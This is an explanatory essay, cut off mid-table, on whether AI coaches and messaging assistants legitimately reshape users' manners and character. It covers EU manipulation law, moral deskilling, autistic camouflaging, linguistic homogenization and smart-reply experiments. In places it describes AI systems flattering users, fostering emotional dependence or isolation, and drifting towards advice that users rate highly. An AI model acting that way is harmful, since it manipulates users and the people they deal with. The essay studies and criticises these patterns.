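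Ammann's account requires that Maya start freely and still be able to stop in March and in October. But by December she could still be able to close the app and no longer see why she should. She could protect herself by writing down in January that she wants to be able to say no about money, and asking a friend to remind her in the summer. If she made the note binding, however, it could also block changes that she would have been right to make.

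A defender of the process view can accept that a legitimate process sometimes ends badly, as a fair election can. Maya would then have been unlucky, but the assistant wouldn't have wronged her. Anyone who thinks it did wrong her has to appeal to something besides the process, such as her lost ability to refuse.

The requirement that people be able to stop can also be too strict. Someone with an addiction may enter a clinic that keeps their phone and car keys for a month, because they know they will want to leave. It seems reasonable to count this as a use of self-determination, at least if the restriction is limited and they understood it when they agreed. An AI coach that was hard to cancel would need a similar agreement, and the companion app in Maya's second case had no such agreement.

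### The ban on manipulation in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative AI systems, is partly about process. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission reads the rule, but doesn't bind the courts. The Commission favours a narrow reading, partly because the fines are so high.

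The ban applies to a system that a company sells or uses only if the system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts someone's behaviour, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The technique has to be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission doesn't require it to be secret, since people may notice a manipulative technique and still be unable to resist it. A human doesn't have to intend the manipulation either, because a system can learn it from its training data or human feedback. Honest argument is lawful persuasion, so of Maya's three assistants, the one that argues its case would pass, but the flatterer might not.

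The distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group, but they can consider a particular individual if the manipulation is personalised, as it could be with a coach that knows Maya well. The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person must understand, among other things, the system's possible effects on their own behaviour. Many people who use an AI coach probably lack that understanding, but the technique must also have caused the impairment.

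Significant harm is the requirement that ordinary coaching is least likely to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on the user or someone else. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Softening a text to a sister or becoming more tactful rarely causes significant harm. The companion app that isolated Maya might cause such harm if she became seriously dependent on it. One of the Commission's examples is an app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. But a companion that is merely designed to be more engaging falls outside the ban if serious harm is unlikely.

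Because of this requirement, a system can lawfully use a bad process if the results are harmless. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers significant harm unlikely, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are greater. On the process view, the first question is whether the users agreed to such techniques. The Commission does mention consent in another example, a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques openly and lets users refuse them.

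EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, but it applies to commercial practices. So it would more easily cover a coach that flattered Maya into buying a subscription than one that flattered her into being tactful.

### The proposal to cover preferences

Article 5(1)(a) is also a poor fit for gradual change. Maya made hundreds of small decisions during her year, and perhaps none of them did any harm on its own.

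Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed that the law also ban AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. The 2023 draft they were commenting on, like the final text, referred to behaviour. They argued that preferences and behaviour influence each other. A system could change what someone likes with no visible effect on what they do at first, and harmful behaviour might follow much later. A regulator who looked only for distorted behaviour could miss the cause.

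This proposal might cover the messaging program that made Maya dislike blunt people, but a court would have to decide when a preference is distorted and when it has merely changed. Franklin and colleagues define preferences broadly, as any conscious or unconscious process that makes people like or dislike something. By that definition, songs, advertisements and conversations change preferences all the time. They suggest identifying manipulative techniques by asking whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether it influences them systematically rather than by accident, and how aware people are of the influence. They admit the last test can fail, since people may recognise a guilt trip and still be manipulated by it. The tests could help a court identify suspicious methods, but the court would still have to decide which changes in preferences are legitimate.

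The Commission also recognises in its guidelines that manipulation can impair how people form opinions and beliefs, and that psychological harm can build up over time. But distorted behaviour is still a requirement.

The EU has since amended the Act for the first time, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It adds two prohibitions to Article 5, covering apps that create fake nude images of people and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* reports. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Neither extends the ban on manipulation to cover preferences.

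## The view that the person's abilities and character decide

Maya freely agreed to each step towards gentleness, and by December she couldn't refuse her sister a loan. Someone who thinks this is bad for her, regardless of how it happened or how she feels about it, takes the character view and judges the change by what she can now do and what sort of person she has become.

This view deals easily with two cases that trouble the others. On this view, Maya's lost ability is still a harm even if she grows content with depending on an assistant. A good upbringing doesn't need the child's consent, because the abilities it gives the child justify it. Abilities are also fairly easy to check. A researcher can run a withdrawal test, which means taking the assistant away and seeing what Maya does, without knowing why the developer built the assistant as it did or waiting for Maya's considered verdict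 on her year.

The best argument for the character view is that the other two views rely on it. To give considered approval, Maya must be able to notice how she has changed and ask whether she likes it. To stop a bad process, she must be able to recognise flattery and say no. If coaching weakened these abilities, her approval would mean little and she would probably never use her freedom to quit.

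### Why virtue needs practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the loss of such abilities moral deskilling. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she warned that automated weapons could cause it among soldiers, but most of her reasoning applies to any virtue and any tool.

Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people become honest by telling the truth again and again, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest. In time they see for themselves why honesty is good, and they learn whom to tell, when, how and how much. This skill isn't enough for virtue, since a con artist may also know how to break bad news well. But nobody can be reliably virtuous without it, because people who want to do right but lack the skill will often do it badly. So if a machine takes over the practice, people may lose both the skill and the virtue.

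Suppose Maya's sister asks for money again and Maya types a furious reply. Without an assistant, she might delete it and wait until morning, and so practice patience. If the assistant rewrites the message in two seconds to sound patient, Maya misses that practice. The same goes for honesty. Deciding how much to say about the car, and when, takes the skill Vallor describes, and Maya has left that decision to the assistant.

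This argument doesn't count against every kind of coaching. Rehearsal gives Maya more practice. An assistant could also provide the example that beginners need by showing her one kind reply and leaving the next one to her. Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it. She notes that computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do harder things, and that people in the 1920s wrongly feared the telephone would ruin their ability to deal with one another.

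The risk may be greater for young people. Maya learned to quarrel and make up before she had an assistant, but a fourteen-year-old who has always had one may never learn. The media scholar Charles Ess, who builds on Vallor's earlier work on social media, calls this "no-skilling".

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd criticises Vallor for focusing too much on individuals and argues that deskilling comes mainly from changes in institutions. If Maya's employer expects forty polished replies a day, she will let an assistant write them no matter how patient she is, and telling her to practise more won't help much.

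### Helpers who try to become unnecessary

Therapists and coaches already have an ideal close to the character view, in which the client finds the goals and the helper works towards no longer being needed. Much of this ideal comes from the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who developed client-centred therapy in the 1940s. He believed that people naturally tend to develop towards something more complex and complete, and *Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1986) describes the therapist's aim as releasing this tendency. The therapist listens closely, accepts the client and tries to understand them, but lets the client choose the direction.

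The International Coaching Federation (ICF), a professional body, has turned a similar ideal into rules. Under its core competencies for coaches (ICF, 2025), clients choose their goals and decide what would count as success. Coaches may challenge clients and share knowledge, but "without attachment", meaning without being overly invested in a particular outcome. According to Abner, Lake and OShea (2025) in *Global Coaching Insights*, this rules out, for example, telling clients that something works for most people and that they should try it. By that standard, a chatbot isn't coaching when it tells a user which message to send.

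EMCC's *Global Code of Ethics* (2025), which several professional bodies have signed, tells coaches to promote clients' independence and self-reliance and to continue the work only for as long as suits the goals. The code and ICF's competencies set out the profession's aims. The code isn't legally binding, and ICF based its competencies on data from nearly 3,000 coaches about their work. Those data can't show whether clients later managed alone.

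ICF's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) also sets a standard for AI coaches, which should be "mostly non-directive" and foster independence. They should help clients come up with their own solutions and think through the consequences. They must ask before they start coaching and explain how to find a human coach. At the advanced level, they should also praise clients accurately and honestly to keep them practising.

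Two features weaken this standard. Developers may certify their own products and choose which elements to meet. At the advanced level, the application should also suggest new goals based on the client's "evolving preferences", which the application may have helped to change. If months of coaching have made Maya gentler, a system that follows her preferences may suggest becoming gentler still.

General-purpose assistants have a different job, since most people who ask them for a message want it written for them. Their developers also gain when subscribers stay. Human coaches who charge by the session face the same temptation to keep clients, but their professional code requires them to resist it. Eugenia Rho, a computer scientist who helped build a rehearsal tool called CommCoach, told Virginia Tech that an AI that always handles the difficult parts of communication could improve people's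 results now but weaken their skills later. She and her doctoral student Lance Wilhelm are studying whether practice with a simulated colleague avoids that loss of skill.

### A month without the assistant

People disagree about whether losing a skill matters if a machine can do the job. In *The AI Bargain*, Graeff (2026) paraphrases Vallor's warning that AI may erode people's ability to deliberate, just as GPS has eroded their ability to find their way with a map.

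Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Who's in Charge?* that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing any power over their life. They are concerned with situational disempowerment, which occurs when an AI moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't their own, or actions that conflict with their values. On this account, losing a skill matters only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make their own value judgments or act on their values.

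Suppose Maya's assistant fails for all of March. Perhaps she just writes messages more slowly and clumsily. She still sees that her sister is ashamed about money, knows what she wants to say, and phones when she can't find the words. For Sharma and colleagues, this is like forgetting the stars. Vallor might regret it a little, as she regrets the loss of handicrafts even where machines make equally good things, but Maya has kept her patience and judgment.

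March could go worse for Maya. She might want to be kind but find that every message she writes comes out cruel, until she stops writing. Or her sister might write "fine, whatever", and Maya can't tell whether her sister is hurt or whether she owes her an apology. In the first case Maya can't act on her values, and in the second she can't see or judge the situation, so the loss is serious on both accounts.

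Sharma and colleagues' account and Vallor's differ mainly about February, when the assistant still worked. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities. If the assistant helped Maya understand her sister, and its messages expressed what she cared about, she wasn't disempowered in February. Vallor's argument implies that she had already lost some of her patience by then, and that the failure in March only revealed it. A more reliable service would address the worry about failures like the one in March, but not the worry that Maya was losing patience while the assistant worked.

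The test Sharma and colleagues propose seems right for spelling and polish. But tact is less like navigation than it looks, because people often work out what they think while they search for words. Maya may realise that she is envious rather than angry only because her third attempt at a message sounds false. If she lets the AI choose the words, she may also do less of the noticing and judging herself, and that loss would matter by their test too.

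EMCC's code requires human coaches to have a continuity plan in case they fall ill or die, and to share it so that clients are prepared. The developer of an AI coach could do the same, or could design the coach to leave one message in five to Maya, so that she finds out before March what she can do alone.

### Who decides what good conduct is

Anyone who says that coaching has left Maya's character in good order has to decide what good order is, including whether a tactful person is better than a blunt one. Under the approval view, Maya decides this herself, but the character view seems to need an answer that could override hers.

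Vallor accepts that cultures, periods and social roles define and rank the virtues differently, but sees a good deal of overlap. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she looks for what Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics share about how people become good. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists seven elements, including habit, self-examination, directing one's own development and noticing what matters morally in a situation. These elements don't settle how blunt Maya should be. Vallor's list of virtues includes both honesty and civility, but people who value both still disagree about the sentence on the car.

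*Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves*, a review of Vallor's later book *The AI Mirror* (2024) in the Christian magazine Comment, presses this point. Vallor writes that people's moral confidence is gradually eroding, and the reviewer can't tell what standard she uses to measure this. The reviewer thinks the answer requires a religious account of what human beings are for. Many readers would reject that account, which illustrates how hard it would be for a developer to build any such account into a product for everybody.

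It is hard for a coach to avoid the question by following Rogers and giving no direction. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax analysed recordings of one of Rogers's long therapies. He found that Rogers responded with more warmth and empathy to some kinds of remark than to others, and that the client came to make most of the favoured kinds more often. This was a single case, but Rogers was trying harder than almost anyone not to steer. An AI coach that never gives Maya an instruction could still teach her a norm through what it praises and what it asks about next.

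### Autistic users and camouflaging

Autistic people have more reason than most to ask whose norms a coach is teaching. Many speak more directly than others expect, make less eye contact or miss hints, and others often judge them harshly for it.

Some want help with this, and coaching can bring them closer to people. In 2009 Elizabeth Laugeson and colleagues tested a course for autistic teenagers on making and keeping friends. Among the 33 teenagers in the study, those who had taken the course hosted more get-togethers than those still waiting for a place. An AI coach can also answer questions that are embarrassing or risky to ask a colleague. JiWoong Jang and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic adults ask about their own social difficulties at work, once with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and once with a person posing as a chatbot. The participants strongly preferred the real chatbot, but a coach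 who specialises in supporting autistic job-seekers thought some of its advice was questionable. On the approval view, the participants' preference would outweigh the coach's worry. Anyone who holds the character view has to take that worry seriously, though the coach's own idea of good conduct can be questioned in the same way.

Other autistic people fear that such training teaches them to hide. Researchers call this camouflaging, which means concealing autistic traits or performing learned behaviour to pass as non-autistic, for example by forcing eye contact or preparing scripts for small talk. Laura Hull and colleagues (2017) asked 92 autistic adults about camouflaging. The adults said they did it to fit in, get jobs and form relationships, which are much the same as the aims of people who seek coaching. Many found it exhausting, and some felt they were losing sight of who they were. Sarah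 Cassidy and colleagues (2018) found that autistic adults who camouflaged more were more likely to be suicidal. This doesn't show that camouflaging was the cause, since bad treatment by others may lead people both to camouflage and to become suicidal. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American organisation run by autistic people, opposes therapies that aim to make autistic people appear non-autistic.

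The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, questions the assumption that autistic people are the ones who lack a skill. In 2012 he described a "double empathy problem" in which autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, but only autistic people get training. Catherine Crompton and colleagues have since found that autistic people pass information to one another as well as non-autistic people do. A coach that took this seriously would also help a non-autistic manager understand that an autistic employee's one-line email isn't rude.

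Both sides could accept some kinds of coaching. A chatbot that explains that "we should get lunch sometime" often isn't an invitation gives an autistic user information to use as they choose. A chatbot that tells the same user to hold eye contact for three seconds and talk less about trains is asking for a performance. That can still be useful in a job interview, if the user can drop it afterwards among friends. On the character view, learning a convention adds to a person's abilities unless they become afraid to ignore it, which is a loss of ability.

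Noora, a Stanford chatbot that trains autistic people to respond with empathy, raises the same question even if its training works. A user may learn to give the replies most people expect, but a trial that scores those replies can't show whether the user has gained a way to connect with people or another behavior they have to perform.

### Cultural norms and norms that users choose

Standards of directness also vary between cultures. In 1989 the linguists Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Juliane House compared how students phrased requests in the same everyday situations. Speakers of Argentinian Spanish were the most direct, followed by speakers of Hebrew, and speakers of Australian English were the least direct. A coach that treated the Australian phrasing as the standard for politeness would correct most Argentinians for talking normally. If Maya's family has always argued loudly and made up over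 dinner, her sister might find her new softness cold.

One reply is that the user can choose the norm, so the coach doesn't have to. An Argentinian who has moved to Sydney could ask for help sounding less abrupt at work and keep her usual manner at home. IMD's *How AI can coach us to improve how we communicate* (2026) suggests asking an AI to recast a conversation for another culture, to reveal hidden assumptions. But it warns that AI can struggle with cultural nuance, so the user may get a stereotype of the other culture.

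It is also hard to build a coach that has no norms of its own. According to Virginia Tech, CommCoach should help users develop their own style, but its developers have also optimised it for certain skills, including being clear and direct while attending to the other person, paraphrasing what they say, and meeting emotion with curiosity. Many people would welcome these skills, but together they form a particular style, familiar from management training. A user who doesn't know of any other style can hardly choose one. And an autistic employee whose manager punishes directness may choose to be indirect only because they need to keep their job.

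If the user's choice decides everything, the character view becomes the approval view again. A defender can avoid this by judging only the abilities that almost any norm requires. Whether Maya wants to be blunt or gentle, she needs to be able to notice how her words affect people, hold back when she means to, say something unwelcome when she has to, and change her mind about how she wants to be. Coaching that weakens these abilities is bad for her under either norm. This modest version explains what went wrong with the loan, and a developer can apply it without deciding how tactful people should be.

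But the modest version barely covers what people use their abilities for. A man could ask an AI to coach him in never apologising and always winning, then practise on his own until he was very good at both and needed no help, while his wife and children had to live with the result.

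## The view that other people have a say

The man who learned never to apologise wanted the change, the AI coached him honestly, and he no longer needs its help. That makes the change legitimate on the approval view, the process view and the modest version of the character view. On the fourth view, it is still illegitimate, because he can't consent on behalf of his wife and children. A social habit is a way of treating other people, so it always affects someone who didn't choose it, whereas taking up mountaineering mostly endangers the climber.

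Having a say can't mean having a veto, because then Maya's sister could forbid her to learn how to refuse a loan, and a bullying husband could forbid his wife to use a coach that helped her stand up to him. So a defender of this view has to explain which interests of other people count. The main candidates are a recipient's interest in what a message reveals, a community's interest in keeping its ways of speaking, and everyone's interest in who sets the standard.

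### What a message tells the person who receives it

In a Google ad for Gemini, a father has it write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic sprinter. The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, objects that an Olympian wants a child's real enthusiasm and doesn't need perfect grammar. A clumsy letter would at least have shown that the girl sat down and thought about the sprinter.

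*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) explains this with the idea of an honest signal, a sign that is reliable because it takes effort or is hard to fake. Putting a feeling into words takes effort, so the words are some evidence of the feeling. If an assistant supplies them, the recipient can't tell whether the sender is sorry or only knows they ought to be. Maya's sister loses this evidence even if Maya is sincere, and if she doesn't suspect that Maya had help, she will still treat the words as evidence.

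Polished wording can also hide what the sender feels. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had small open models polish messages, then tested how well other models could read the writer's attitude. In one test, half of a pool of commenters polished their comments with Llama-3.1-8B, and a reader model tried to pick out the most hostile tenth of the pool. It found 73% of the hostile commenters who had written unaided and 6% of those who had polished. Training the reader on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility, because mild and vicious comments had become nearly identical. Polishing preserved signs of distress much better. The effect also depends on how heavily a model edits, since one that changed only a tenth of the words hid very little. The readers were all models, and a sister who has known Maya for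 thirty years may notice more.

Maya's sister may not have a right to all this information. People have long hidden their anger by waiting until morning to reply, and Chen and Chen accept that polishing a message gives its sender some privacy.

The philosopher Davide Battisti makes a narrower claim, that people owe it to each other to do certain things themselves. In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (2025), Battisti imagines that Jamie, after a quarrel, pastes messages from their partner Kia into ChatGPT and sends back what it writes. The replies express what Jamie means, and the couple make up. Many people would still feel that Jamie has wronged Kia. Kia might mind even if Jamie had told her, so secrecy doesn't fully explain the wrong. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since some people apologise well with little effort. Jamie may also be committed, since an insecure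 partner might turn to ChatGPT because the relationship matters so much.

Battisti's explanation is that the value of some acts depends on who performs them. If he has promised his partner he'll mow the lawn, he can pay a gardener to do it, because she just wants it mown. If her sister has died, he can't send a psychologist to console her in his place, even one who would do it better. He thinks apologies are like consolation. The person apologising has to do the thinking and feeling, and the partner has to be able to recognise the apology as the apologiser's own.

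By this test, an assistant may correct Maya's spelling or ask questions that help her work out why she is angry, but it shouldn't write her apology. The same limits apply to a human ghostwriter. The Prindle Institute (2023) calls it "emotional outsourcing" when a teenager's mother writes his apology for him. Gradual change passes the test, as in Battisti's example of a shy man who takes acting classes and whose partner can follow how he changes. So Maya can give her sister what Battisti thinks she owes her by learning tact over a year, but not by sending perfect drafts written by the assistant.

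The philosopher Andrea Lavazza objected that Jamie might work on the apology with ChatGPT, find words they had lacked, and learn to apologise better. In his reply, *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025), Battisti agrees that this could help the relationship. But he says Kia couldn't tell which part of the apology was Jamie's, so she might have to wait and see whether Jamie had learned anything.

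Battisti also accepts that these duties depend on what the two people can reasonably expect of each other. Maya's sister might welcome a drafted apology, especially if she would otherwise get none. If Maya asks her and she agrees, the objection mostly disappears, though Maya can't ask a whole community in the same way.

### How everyone can gain and the group still lose

Some families apologise by cooking dinner, others by teasing the person they have hurt until both laugh. Such customs could disappear without anyone deciding to give them up, if each family member asks an assistant how to apologise and gets a sensible answer. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) describes variety in language as a shared resource that people can deplete through individually reasonable choices.

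Outsiders benefit from this variety too. Someone whose grief doesn't fit the usual condolences may need the friend who jokes at funerals. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that losing unusual voices leaves everyone worse off, partly because rare behaviour can show people how to adapt to new situations. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that models rarely suggest ways of describing experience that are scarce in their training data. Members of small groups could then find it harder to make themselves understood, even if everyone who accepted a suggestion did so freely.

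Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically how this can happen. Each writer chooses how far to move from their own style towards the assistant's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Let *b* be how much they gain from sounding clear and polished, *c* how much they mind not sounding like themselves, and *θ* how much they value being different from other people. If these values are the same for everyone and people's quirks are unrelated, each writer's best choice is

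(*b* − *θ*) / (*b* − *θ* + *c*),

but the choice that would be best for the group is

(*b* − 2*θ*) / (*b* − 2*θ* + *c*).

Both formulas give 0 if the numerator is negative. The group's formula counts *θ* twice because a writer who keeps their own style also gives everyone else something to differ from, and the writer ignores that benefit when choosing for themselves.

If *b* is 3 and the other two values are 1, each writer moves two-thirds of the way towards the assistant, though they would all be better off if everyone moved only halfway. If *b* is 1.5 instead, each moves a third of the way, though it would be best if nobody moved.

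This is why individual approval can't settle the matter. The writers in the first example would all say no if we asked whether they want to use the assistant less while everyone else carries on as before, but they would all say yes if we asked whether they want everyone to use it less. A developer who surveys users about their own experience is asking something close to the first question, and could get perfect scores while the group becomes worse off.

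The model is about writing style, and nobody has measured *θ* for manners. People may care very little whether others punctuate differently but care a lot whether their friends are funny in different ways.

Warmth could have a similar problem. A grandchild who sends his grandmother a beautifully worded birthday message seems thoughtful, but if all ten grandchildren send one, none of them stands out, and she can no longer tell who took trouble over it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* warns of a race in which people need ever warmer words to have the effect plain ones once had.

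### Manners that nobody voted on

Suppose a developer finds that users rate answers higher when they recommend keeping a distance from difficult relatives, and the next version recommends it slightly more often. Millions of people with a quarrel at home now get that advice, though nobody at the company decided that families should see less of each other. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that small, lasting influences like this can add up, and that developers limit what users can choose, because users can't select a suggestion the model never makes.

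Some of this influence is deliberate. Rios-Sialer writes that AI companies train models towards behaviour they consider safe and desirable, and that this training often narrows other behaviour unintentionally. The public can criticise the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but these don't settle how soon after a quarrel someone should apologise.

Competition gives users some protection, since Maya can switch assistants if she dislikes the advice she gets, but her sister can't choose which assistant Maya uses.

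### Manners have always had teachers

One argument on the other side is that people have copied their manners from commercial products for centuries. In 1687 John Hill published *The Young Secretary's Guide*, a book of model letters that was in its twentieth edition by 1719. Bray (2024), in *The Letter-Writing Manual and the Epistolary Novel*, counts 138 letters in it, 28 of which answer another letter in the book. In one, an uncle scolds his nephew for his debaucheries. In the next, the nephew admits some youthful follies but says that people have exaggerated them. A guilty nephew could copy out this reply, much as people now tap a smart reply.

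These books taught conduct as well as wording. Gardner's *Gossip, Flattery, and Flirtation* describes a manual that the printer and novelist Samuel Richardson published in 1741. According to its full title, it teaches readers "how to think and act Justly and Prudently", and its 173 letters include a father's warning against drink and an uncle's complaint about his niece's mannish riding clothes. Emily Post's *Etiquette* (1922) covered behaviour in society, in business and at home. Neither Richardson nor Post was elected to set standards of conduct. Schools have also long corrected how children speak, and in 1926 the BBC set up a committee to advise its announcers on pronunciation.

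If so, Maya has no neutral state to return to. Her bluntness came from her parents, her school and television, and she didn't approve these influences in advance. Older manners had faults too. *Social dimensions of layout in eighteenth-century letters and letter-writing manuals* cites William Fulwood, who in 1586 advised letter-writers to consider whether the recipient was rich or poor. A rule that protected existing manners from AI would preserve whatever earlier teachers had left behind, including deference to the rich.

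Convergence could also be an improvement. If millions of people learn to listen before they correct someone, their families benefit, and few people would miss the insults this replaces. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, convergence does no harm if people place no value on being different. Convergence can also make things fairer. Hill's book helped newly literate people write business and legal letters, and Liapis and Panagopoulos note that AI can help people who never learned the language of official complaints. The wives and sisters whose interests this view is meant to protect might well favour the assistant.

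This is a strong case against anyone who objects to AI simply because it shapes manners. But earlier teachers' standardising of manners wasn't necessarily legitimate. Some schools in Wales used to punish children for speaking Welsh, and few people would defend that now. Even with no neutral state to measure against, we can compare one design of assistant with another, or with how people would have changed without an assistant.

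Whether kinder words are an improvement depends on what else changes. If a man still despises his wife but sends her gentler messages, she loses a warning that she would not need if he had stopped despising her. People can also agree to give up insults without agreeing on how to apologise, so an assistant could discourage cruelty and still let each family make up in its own way, whether over dinner or by teasing.

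### Where AI may differ

Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that print, dictionaries and schools also standardised language. They think AI is new because it combines several features. It writes new text for each user while the user is working out what to say, and it does so on a huge scale. A few companies supply it, and users can't see how those companies shaped the range of suggestions. These are mostly facts about the products, and the effects of these features on manners still have to be checked.

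A few companies supply most assistants. Whether this makes manners more alike depends on whether their assistants give similar advice about the same quarrel, and whether people follow it. The number of suppliers is a poor guide to how similar the advice is. Buyers of letter-writing manuals had many titles to choose from, but their authors copied one another. Bray found the same courtship in manuals of 1699 and 1705, with the couple's names changed from Roger and Margery to Humphrey and Dorothy.

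AI advice is also private and tailored. Gardner remarks that two suitors who copied the same flattery from the same pamphlet, for the same woman, would have had to explain themselves. An assistant would probably give them different wording, so she couldn't catch them even if both were following the same plan. The public can also criticise a printed book more easily than advice given in millions of private chats.

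But tailoring could preserve variety. In simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, variety ended up three times as high when each assistant learned only from its own user as when it learned only from the whole group. Researchers would have to check whether real assistants pick up Maya's own manner, or only facts about her such as her sister's name.

The third difference is feedback, since developers may train later models on text people wrote with earlier ones. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a cycle in which limited variety in training data leads to limited variety in what models write, which then shapes what people expect. Thejaswi and colleagues found more mixed results. If everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining changes the common style but leaves the differences between people as large as before. In their main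 simulation, where some people conformed more than others, retraining reduced variety.

Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that feedback doesn't require retraining the AI, because people also pick up phrases from each other's AI-assisted messages. Manners would have kept changing without AI, so to measure its effect, researchers have to estimate how manners would have changed anyway.

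## Do suggested replies and drafts change how people treat each other?

Research on smart replies and drafts is most relevant to the view that other people have a say, because researchers can measure how recipients respond to the messages. It is also relevant to the process view when the tone of the suggestions influences people who never chose that tone, and it would be relevant to the character view if writers stayed changed without the assistant. It is of little use to the approval view, because researchers rarely asked writers whether they were glad of the change.

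### Smart replies between strangers

In the founding study, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues ran two randomised experiments before ChatGPT's release. In these, 1,020 workers from the site Mechanical Turk chatted by text in pairs. In the first experiment, 219 pairs had to agree on three ways the site could better handle work that clients unfairly reject. Each person was randomly assigned to see Google's smart replies or not, so both people had them in some pairs, only one in others, and neither in the rest. Participants didn't know whether their partner had them.

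Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. It was harder to find out how the replies affected the two people's opinions of each other. Cheerful people may tap "Sounds good!" more often and also be more likeable, so comparing heavy users with light users could mislead. Hohenstein and colleagues relied on the random assignment instead, using a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form,

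effect of use = difference in ratings / difference in share of smart replies,

where both differences are between partners who had smart replies and partners who didn't. Suppose that partners who had them score 2 points higher on some scale, and that having them raises their share of smart replies by 20 percentage points. Then each extra 10 percentage points of smart replies adds about 1 point.

By this method, people found their partners more cooperative and felt closer to them when the partners used more smart replies. The estimates are rough, and the true effect on cooperation could plausibly be between a sixth of the estimate and nearly twice it. The method also assumes that having smart replies available affected the partner only through the smart replies people sent. If reading the suggestions also changed what people typed themselves, part of the effect came from that.

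Suspected use had the opposite association. After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often their partner had used them. The more use people suspected, the less cooperative and the more domineering they found their partner, and the less close they felt. This held even after the researchers allowed for actual use. People's guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so some partners probably got low ratings for smart replies they never sent. But suspicion was not randomly assigned, so someone who already found their partner cold might have decided, when asked, that a machine must have been writing.

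In the second experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues gave each of 291 pairs either Google's smart replies, only positive suggestions such as "I like it", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. They used software to score the emotional tone of the conversations. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions did (*d* = 0.35) or than Google's smart replies did (*d* = 0.32). Google's smart replies didn't make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions.

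When the researchers left out the smart replies and scored only what people had typed, the differences almost vanished, so the change in tone came from the suggestions people sent. In the first experiment, however, people whose partners used more smart replies typed more positive messages themselves. People may become warmer when their partners do, but then the second experiment should have shown some sign of this too.

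Whoever writes the suggestions can therefore shift the mood of a conversation somewhat.

### Who gets the blame

Smart replies may also change whom people blame when a conversation goes badly. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students message a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. They analysed the conversations of 98 students, half of whom used Google's Allo, an app with smart replies, and half WhatsApp without them. After some small talk, each pair had ten minutes to agree on which five of nine people should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner followed a script, agreeing with some students and obstructing others until time ran out.

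Students whose conversations failed then divided responsibility for the failure. They gave their partner 83.5% of it on WhatsApp and 64.0% on Allo. Their own share was about the same in both apps, so the difference went to the AI. It got about 16% on average, even though the partner had never used a smart reply. A few students blamed the AI heavily, and most blamed it little or not at all. Students also trusted their partner more on Allo, whether or not the conversation had succeeded.

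A "moral crumple zone" originally meant a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the plant operators did after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Here some of the blame for a person's behavior fell on the machine. That might help two people make up after a misunderstanding, but it might also excuse someone who had been deliberately difficult, as this partner had.

The shift may be smaller than it looks. Only Allo users could choose "AI" as an answer, and their percentages had to add up to 100, so some may have given it a share only because it was on the form. The two apps also differed in ways other than their smart replies, which could explain some of the extra trust.

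### Drafts in another culture's style

Today's assistants write whole messages, which gives them more room to change a writer's manner. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to an imagined boss, in their own language. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision and refused a task. Everyone wrote the first email unaided. For each of the other two, they could call up an AI draft and edit it as they liked. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

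The researchers counted signs of an indirect style, such as apologies and polite requests, per 100 words. Japanese participants used more of them when writing unaided. The drafts changed the counts as follows.

| Change in indirect markers per 100 words | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
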